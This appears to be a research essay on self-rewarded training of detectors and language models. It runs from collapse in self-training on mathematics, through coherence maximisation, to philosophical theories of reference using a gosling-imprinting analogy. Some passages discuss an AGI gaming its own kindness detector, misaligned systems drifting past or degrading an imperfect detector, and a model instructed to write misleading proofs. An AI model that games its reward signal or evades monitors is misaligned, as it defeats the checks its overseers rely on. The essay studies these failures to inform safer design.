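Small training sets are safer. Shafayat and colleagues saw no collapse when they trained the model only on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. They suggest that it quickly settled on an answer to each problem and then had little left to learn. Training compares each solution's reward with the average for that problem, so when all the solutions agree, they all earn the same reward and the weights stop changing. With a large training set, the model keeps encountering problems on which its answers differ, and it may eventually learn the habit that makes its answers agree on every problem.

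Training on easier problems also helps. When Shafayat and colleagues kept only the easiest third of the hard training set, the model continued to improve over three passes through the data. They could choose these problems without an answer key by taking the ones on which the model's answers agreed most. This supports a high confidence threshold at the start of training, as in Byrnes's rule. But agreement also rises during a collapse, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. The researchers used true answers to 1% of the problems for that.

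Another remedy is to take the votes from the original model and never update them. In the same study, this made training much more stable and left it about as effective. Wilson and colleagues found, however, that votes from the original model gave much less of the correct change than votes from the current one, despite being nearly as accurate. Both results may be right, since fresh votes could be more useful for the next step while fixed votes can't collapse along with the model. The choice resembles that between updating and freezing a mother detector, except that a mathematics problem keeps the same answer throughout training.

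He and colleagues see more promise in checks that don't depend on the model's confidence, such as running a program or verifying a formal proof. A proof checker doesn't become easier to pass as the model changes.

### What the pretrained model contributes

These language models began self-training with far more knowledge than a mother detector has after imprinting. Pretraining had taught them to predict a vast amount of text, much of it about mathematics, so their most common answer was often right, or at least not systematically wrong. Models gained less from self-training when they knew less to begin with. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, its accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

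Jiaxin Wen and colleagues introduced internal coherence maximisation (ICM) in 2025. ICM searches for a set of answers to many questions in which each answer is easy to predict from the others, rather than checking whether a model repeats its answer to one question. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026) report in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* that ICM matched the results of training on true labels, but is limited to questions with a few possible answers, such as multiple choice.

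Qiu and colleagues also tried to prove why such methods work. They define the coherence of a set of answers a₁ to aₙ as

log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + … + log₂ P(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

where P is the probability that the model gives each answer after seeing the earlier ones. (ICM uses a close relative of this sum, in which the model sees all the other answers.) The sum is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. If we reverse its sign, it is also roughly the number of bits needed to write the set down in a code based on the model's predictions. The most coherent set is therefore the one with the shortest description.

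In their example, someone may have mustard, mayonnaise or another sauce with a burger, and ketchup, mayonnaise or another sauce with fries. Mustard is the most likely choice for the burger and ketchup for the fries, at 35% each. But the probability of that combination is only 17.5%, while the probability of mayonnaise with both is 30%. Mayonnaise with both is therefore the most coherent pair of answers, taking 1.74 bits to describe compared with 2.51 for mustard and ketchup, although mayonnaise is not the best guess for either food on its own.

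A set of answers with a short description is unlikely to fit a group of labelled examples by luck, because at most 2ᵏ sets can have a description of exactly k bits. But the length of a description depends on the probabilities used to build the code. The main theorem proves that a learner that tries to fit some labelled examples while keeping the description short gets the best guarantee of accuracy when those probabilities are as close as possible to the process that generates the true answers. Qiu and colleagues argue that a pretrained model is the best available approximation to that process.

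This result is weaker than a proof that coherent answers are true. The guarantee concerns very unlikely bad outcomes, relies on an assumption that Qiu and colleagues call strong, and requires labelled examples. They conjecture, but don't prove, that a learner can do as well by maximising coherence alone, since the model has already absorbed examples during training. If the new questions are unrelated to that training, the method could lose any amount of accuracy.

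A conspiracy theory can also be coherent, but Qiu and colleagues argue that it would conflict with most of what the model learned in pretraining, which would lower its coherence. They admit that this may not be enough to single out the truth. A mistake common in the training data would presumably survive.

Their experiments give some support to the theory. In one, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately misleading solutions to groups of related mathematics questions, and a much smaller model judged them. The small model assigned the misleading solutions a higher probability when it judged them one at a time. But the honest solutions gained more probability when it judged them together, perhaps because a false argument has to leave out related truths that would expose it. However, GPT-5 was only following an instruction to mislead and had not been trained against this test.

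In another experiment, a model with about a billion parameters repeatedly revised its answers to 100 school mathematics questions based on its other answers. After 40 rounds, its average accuracy had risen from 25% to 36%. Runs were unstable and sometimes collapsed when the model used only its latest answers as context, so the researchers gave equal weight to the original context. The original context and the model's parameters both stayed fixed, which gave the procedure something constant to judge new answers against, like the permanent connections in Rule and O'Leary's longest-lasting readouts.

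### When the gosling acts on its detector

A passive detector scores whatever comes into view. A self-rewarded language model writes the answers it scores, and its training favours those that score highest. A gosling falls between the two, because it can choose which goose to follow but can't make another goose look like its mother. In Byrnes's design, innate circuits reward it for being near whatever triggers its MOMMY assessor.

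In the toy model, this choice can help or harm. With two equally common geese 60° apart, a passive detector settled halfway between them. If the gosling instead follows whichever goose scores higher, a small chance difference decides which one it sees more often. Once it sees that goose three times as often as the other, the template ends up beside her, whether or not she is the mother. If she is the mother, following her also makes tracking easier. When it raises her share of the inputs from 10% to 30%, the fastest drift the template can follow triples to about 0.05° per input.

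Freezing the detector would stop the template from changing, but the gosling would still search for a high score. Suppose the template matches the mother exactly, and the average scores of other geese follow a normal distribution with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A typical goose sets off the detector on about 1% of her appearances. But in a flock of 100, there is a 90% chance that at least one goose has an average score above 3, high enough to set off the detector on nearly 40% of her appearances. A gosling that had lost its mother and compared the whole flock would probably end up beside such a goose. Its search would select a lookalike, much as the search through noise images selected those that resembled Einstein.

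An AGI rewarded for setting off its own kindness detector would have far more options. It could try different actions, descriptions of those actions and perhaps ways of thinking about them until it found some that scored well without being kind. A detector accurate enough to monitor such a system might therefore be a poor source of reward for it.

A related question is whether random change alone can defeat a fixed, imperfect test. In *Will AI systems drift into misalignment?*, Clymer, Westover and Khandelwal examine the hypothesis that an AI system that starts out aligned (behaving as its developers intend) will generally become misaligned after enough modifications, even if developers use such a test to select against misalignment. The test removes the misaligned systems it can detect, so the ones it can't detect accumulate. In their simulation of 10,000 agents, this happened slowly because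 selection also removed the agents that changed fastest. In a second simulation, training against a detector gradually made the detector less reliable, but the model did not become completely misaligned if fooling the detector also made the model less capable. The main counterargument is that hidden misalignment, like alignment, is a very specific condition, so there is no obvious reason for random changes to produce it. One reader added that damage to a language model's later training would probably return it to its pretrained behaviour instead of giving it new goals. Clymer and colleagues guess that the hypothesis is either false or unimportant in practice, but their experiment was inconclusive. After training on neutral instructions, one model hardly changed, while another became more misaligned and then less so.

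## What would make it the same referent

After another goose has captured the toy detector, about 95% of its firings coincide with that goose, so it detects that goose very well and is nearly useless for detecting the mother. Calling its firings errors assumes that the detector is still about the mother, even though almost nothing in its template comes from her by then. The answer to Byrnes's question, whether the detector keeps pointing at the real mother, therefore depends on what makes a detector point at one thing rather than another. Philosophers have asked much the same question about words and thoughts.

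### Whatever seems right

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a man who writes "S" in a calendar whenever he has a certain sensation. He can't define the sign, so he tries to give it a meaning by concentrating on the sensation as he writes. But the next time, he has nothing to go on except his impression that this is the same sensation. Wittgenstein objects that "whatever is going to seem right to me is right", so we can't talk about "right" here.

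The 95% rule resembles this, because the correct answer at each update is whatever the detector is already confident of. Another of Wittgenstein's examples is even closer. Instead of looking at a clock to find out the time, someone moves its hand until the position strikes him as right, and so learns nothing from the clock.

Perhaps one memory could check another. Wittgenstein describes a man who is unsure when his train leaves and tries to check by picturing the timetable. This helps only if he remembers the page correctly. Otherwise it is like buying several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its report is true. A gosling's smell detector can't check sight in this way if it still learns everything from sight. If it stopped learning while sight was accurate, it provides a more independent check, though what it learned may be out of date. Wittgenstein's argument counts against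 checks that depend entirely on what they are checking, but many real checks depend on it only partly.

Philosophers disagree about how to read these passages. *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments* reads them as arguing that a word has meaning only if some uses are correct and others incorrect, a distinction the diarist can't draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* describes a wider dispute over whether the book offers any controversial theses.

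On any reading, the gosling differs from the diarist because other people can observe the mother but not the diarist's sensation. An observer who has put a ring on the mother's leg can see when the detector is firing for a different bird. So the detector can be wrong about whether she is there, even if nothing inside the gosling reveals it. The only point that carries over from the diary is that the detector's confidence is no evidence of its accuracy.

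However, if the observer had put the ring on the other goose, the captured detector would look excellent. The observer can record what sets off the detector but still needs a reason to score it against one bird and not the other.

### Content fixed by learning

Fred Dretske looked for that reason in the detector's training. His 1981 book started from a strict notion of information, which *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (Dretske, 1983) summarises. A signal carries the information that something is true only if the probability that it is true is 1, given the signal and what the receiver already knows. Information in this sense can't be false. If Jimmy has a twin who might walk through the door, seeing Jimmy come in doesn't carry the information that it is Jimmy.

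A detector that is sometimes wrong therefore needs another kind of content. Dretske compares it to a map. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers gave blue ink that job, and it still means water where a mapmaker has put it on dry land by mistake. A structure in the brain gets its job through learning. Adults show a child birds and other things and give feedback on the child's answers until something in the child's head responds consistently to birds. If the child then sees an airplane and says "bird", the child has a false belief.

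On this view, the critical period in imprinting is the learning period that fixes what the detector represents. A gosling that imprinted on a boot has a working boot detector. If it imprinted on its mother, the detector represents her, and if another goose later sets it off, it misrepresents that goose as the mother.

Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*, objects that no principled line separates learning a symbol from using it. Byrnes's frozen detector is less open to this objection than a child is, because its training signal stops for good. The 95% rule removes that advantage. Suppose another goose sets off the detector with 96% confidence. If training is over, this firing is a mistake. But the rule then moves the template towards that goose, just as the innate circuits once moved it towards the mother, so the firing is also part of training. Since the rule applies only to confident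 firings, only the detector's most confident mistakes change it.

In the toy model with η = 0.01, the part of the template that dates from the critical period halves about every 60 to 70 firings. After 500 firings, which take about 6,500 inputs if the template is accurate, that part makes up less than 1% of the template. By then the detector has selected nearly all its training examples itself, and it continues to learn indefinitely.

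A defender of Dretske could insist that only lessons with outside feedback count. This keeps the mother as the referent, but it means the detector's content is fixed by a period that no longer has much influence on it. It also makes later improvement hard to describe. Dretske allows that a child's concept of water may be refined until it resembles the adult one. But refinement and capture can both consist of small updates in response to new examples, so we can call one of them progress only if something other than the updates sets the target.

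### Mother, or mother or boot

Fodor's main objection is now known as the disjunction problem. Suppose the gosling imprinted on its mother, and its detector later fires for a boot. To count that firing as an error, we need the detector to mean "mother". But a boot would presumably have set it off during the critical period too, if one had been there. If we count what would have happened as well as what did, training connected the detector to "mother or boot", and firing for the boot is correct. The same reasoning applies to anything else that sets off the detector, so none of its firings is ever a mistake.

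One reply is that a teacher would have corrected a response to the boot. Fodor rejects this because it makes content depend on the teacher's intentions, which a theory that explains meaning in natural terms can't presuppose. His objection doesn't apply to the gosling, whose teacher is an innate circuit without intentions. But the reply still fails there, because Byrnes's circuit accepts boots and would have confirmed the response. Human developers can appeal to what they would have corrected, because they need a standard for their detector, not a theory of where all meaning comes from.

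Fodor also finds a "principle of charity" in causal theories, under which we take a symbol to represent whatever it correlates with best. We can apply this to the toy detector. The table gives the correlation between its firing and each candidate's presence, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The geese are 60° apart and never appear together.

| Template | Mother | Second goose | Either goose |
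|---|---|---|---|
| On the mother, geese equally common | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.61 |
| Halfway between them, geese equally common | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Captured, second goose three times as common | −0.08 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

The disjunction doesn't always win. "Either goose" turns some false firings into correct ones, but it also adds appearances that the detector misses. At the start, "mother" is the better description. Once the template has settled halfway, "either goose" is better, and after capture the best description is "second goose". (The mother's correlation is then slightly negative because the second goose is never there when she is.)

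This partly answers Fodor, since it lets a detector make some mistakes. But his objection also concerns things that would set off the detector but never appear. It also doesn't solve the problem of capture. If content is whatever correlates best, the detector's content changes along with its template, so the 95% rule counts as succeeding whichever goose the detector ends up tracking.

### Origin and dominant source

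Theories of proper names offer two ways to treat a history like this. On the causal theory, as Michaelson (2022) describes it in *The Vagaries of Reference*, a name refers to whatever people originally gave it to. Each new speaker must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. In Saul Kripke's example, a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark does not meet this condition.

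Evans (1973), in *The Causal Theory of Names*, used the history of "Madagascar" against this view. According to the account he quoted, the word was a corrupt form of the name of part of the African mainland, and it passed to the island because Marco Polo misunderstood what sailors told him. We can suppose that Polo meant to use the name as they did, and that everyone who learned it from him had the same intention. The chain never broke, yet the name now refers to the island. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) places the decisive shift in the 16th century, some 200 years after Polo.

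In Evans's alternative, as *On Causal Theories of Proper Names* describes it, a name refers to the dominant causal source of the information people associate with it. For "Madagascar", that source is now the island.

If origin fixes the referent, the captured detector is still a mother detector, though it detects her very badly. If the dominant source fixes it, the referent changed at some point, and we can calculate when. In the flock where the second goose is 60° from the mother and appears three times as often, with η = 0.01, the second goose causes most of the firings after a little under 600 inputs. By then the template has turned only 11° and the detector still catches 74% of the mother's appearances, so it seems premature to say that it has stopped being about her. But Evans was concerned with accumulated information, which the detector stores in its template. The second goose's contribution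 to the template overtakes the mother's only after about 1,200 inputs, when the template has turned 30°. If the two geese are equally common, the template stops at 30°, halfway between them, and neither is the dominant source.

If there is no lookalike, neither view requires the mother's representation to stay the same for the detector to keep tracking her. The representation could move to an entirely new set of neurons, and she would still be the detector's origin and the source of most of its updates. Wittgenstein makes a similar point about a community in which everyone has a box that nobody else can look into and calls the thing in it a "beetle". The word could still have a use even if the thing constantly changed.

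*On Causal Theories of Proper Names* argues that Evans's view gives unintuitive results in two situations. The first is the qua-problem. A gosling that sees its mother also sees a goose, a bird and a certain shape of head, so seeing her doesn't by itself determine which of these the detector is about. The second is an incorrect causal source, which is much like capture. The paper prefers Michael Devitt's theory, in which later encounters can ground a name in its bearer again, provided the speaker has the right kind of thing in mind. A gosling could meet that condition only if its brain already had some category for mothers or geese.

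Michaelson defends the causal theory differently, by allowing people to rename things without intending to. Whether a slip is a mere mistake or the start of a new use depends on what happens afterwards, much as improvised singing can turn out to be the first example of a new style. In the toy model, suppose the second goose is 70° from the mother and sets off the detector once. Nothing in the detector at that moment shows whether the firing is a mistake or a first step towards capture. If the two geese are equally common, the template stays near the mother, and the firing was a mistake. If the second goose is three times as common, the firing is a first step towards capture, and on this view it may mark the start of a new referent.

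I would be wary of applying Michaelson's test for a new use too directly to a detector. The test is whether people routinely coordinate their thoughts and actions on an object by using the name, and a lone detector has nobody to coordinate with.

### What the detector is for

Fodor's own solution to the disjunction problem appeals to purpose. A voltmeter with corroded terminals may read zero when the voltage is high. Because the device is for measuring voltage, that reading is wrong, rather than a correct report of "no voltage or corroded terminals". The diameter of a coin in someone's pocket varies with both the air temperature and the person's body heat, but the coin isn't for measuring either, so nothing makes its diameter represent one rather than the other. Dretske also appealed to function, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that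 some people therefore call his theory "teleosemantic".

If imprinting evolved because young birds that followed their mothers survived more often, a detector that fires for another goose is failing at its job, no matter how long it has done so or what its template now contains. A detector that learned from a boot has also been wrong from the first day, whereas on Dretske's account it was right.

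It is hard to say exactly what the detector's job is. It might be to find the mother, or to find any adult that will keep the gosling warm and safe. In nature these are nearly always the same bird, so evolutionary history may not determine which job the detector has. If the detector comes to track a different goose, and that goose adopts the gosling, the detector has failed at the first job but succeeded at the second.

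Fodor also objects that if a mechanism's function is to produce a representation only when something is the case, then whatever it produces while functioning normally must be true. During capture, the detector follows the 95% rule exactly, and no part of it breaks. A defender of the teleological view therefore has to attribute the error to the circumstances, such as a flock with too many lookalikes, and explain why those circumstances aren't normal.

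An artificial detector gets its purpose from its developers. If that purpose is to detect kindness, they face what John Wentworth calls the pointers problem. Most things people care about are latent variables, which people infer and never observe directly. To the person who has the concept, such a variable seems to be a thing in the world. The problem is to say what, if anything, it corresponds to in the world or in another system's model of the world. Someone can care about the happiness of ghosts, for example, but a ghost detector would have no referent, however accurate it was, because ghosts don't exist.

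Other concepts are easier to track. Examining one tree helps predict what others are like, so even a system with a very different model of the world would probably find the pattern they share. The same goes for an individual goose. Kindness is harder. People want acts to be kind, not just look kind, but they can label only what they can judge, so their labels may miss the difference. An AGI's model may also have no single variable that matches the human concept, or may split one that used to match into two. After a split, "the same referent" has no obvious meaning until someone decides which of the two variables counts, and that decision seems to belong to the people whose concept it is.

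### A measurement for each view

Each view tells an observer to measure something different, and the verdicts on the captured toy detector differ accordingly.

| What fixes the referent | What to measure | Verdict after capture |
|---|---|---|
| Origin, or a learning period that ends | The share of firings at which the original bird is present | A mother detector that is right about 5% of the time |
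| Best correlation | The correlation of firing with each candidate, including combinations | An accurate detector of the second goose |
| Dominant source | How much each bird has contributed to the current template | The referent changed after about 1,200 inputs |
| Later use | Which bird the detector settles on, and which early firings led there | The referent changed, perhaps as early as the first false trigger |
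| Function | Whether firing leads to the result that the mechanism evolved or was built to produce | A failure, unless the job is to find any protector and the second goose is one |
| Correspondence with the world | Whether a separately trained model has a variable that predicts the same things | The variable for the second goose |

To make these measurements, the observer needs to know which birds were present and, for the origin measure, which bird was there at the start. The measurements can't come from the detector's confidence, or even from the relations within its code, because the whole code can rotate without changing those relations.

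Byrnes's phrase "real mother" favours origin or function over best correlation as the test of sameness. For a goose, a leg ring is enough to check origin. For kindness, the nearest equivalent is the stored set of labelled examples, which the detector's updates can't alter. But developers would sometimes have to revise the labels when the system met situations that the original judges never considered.
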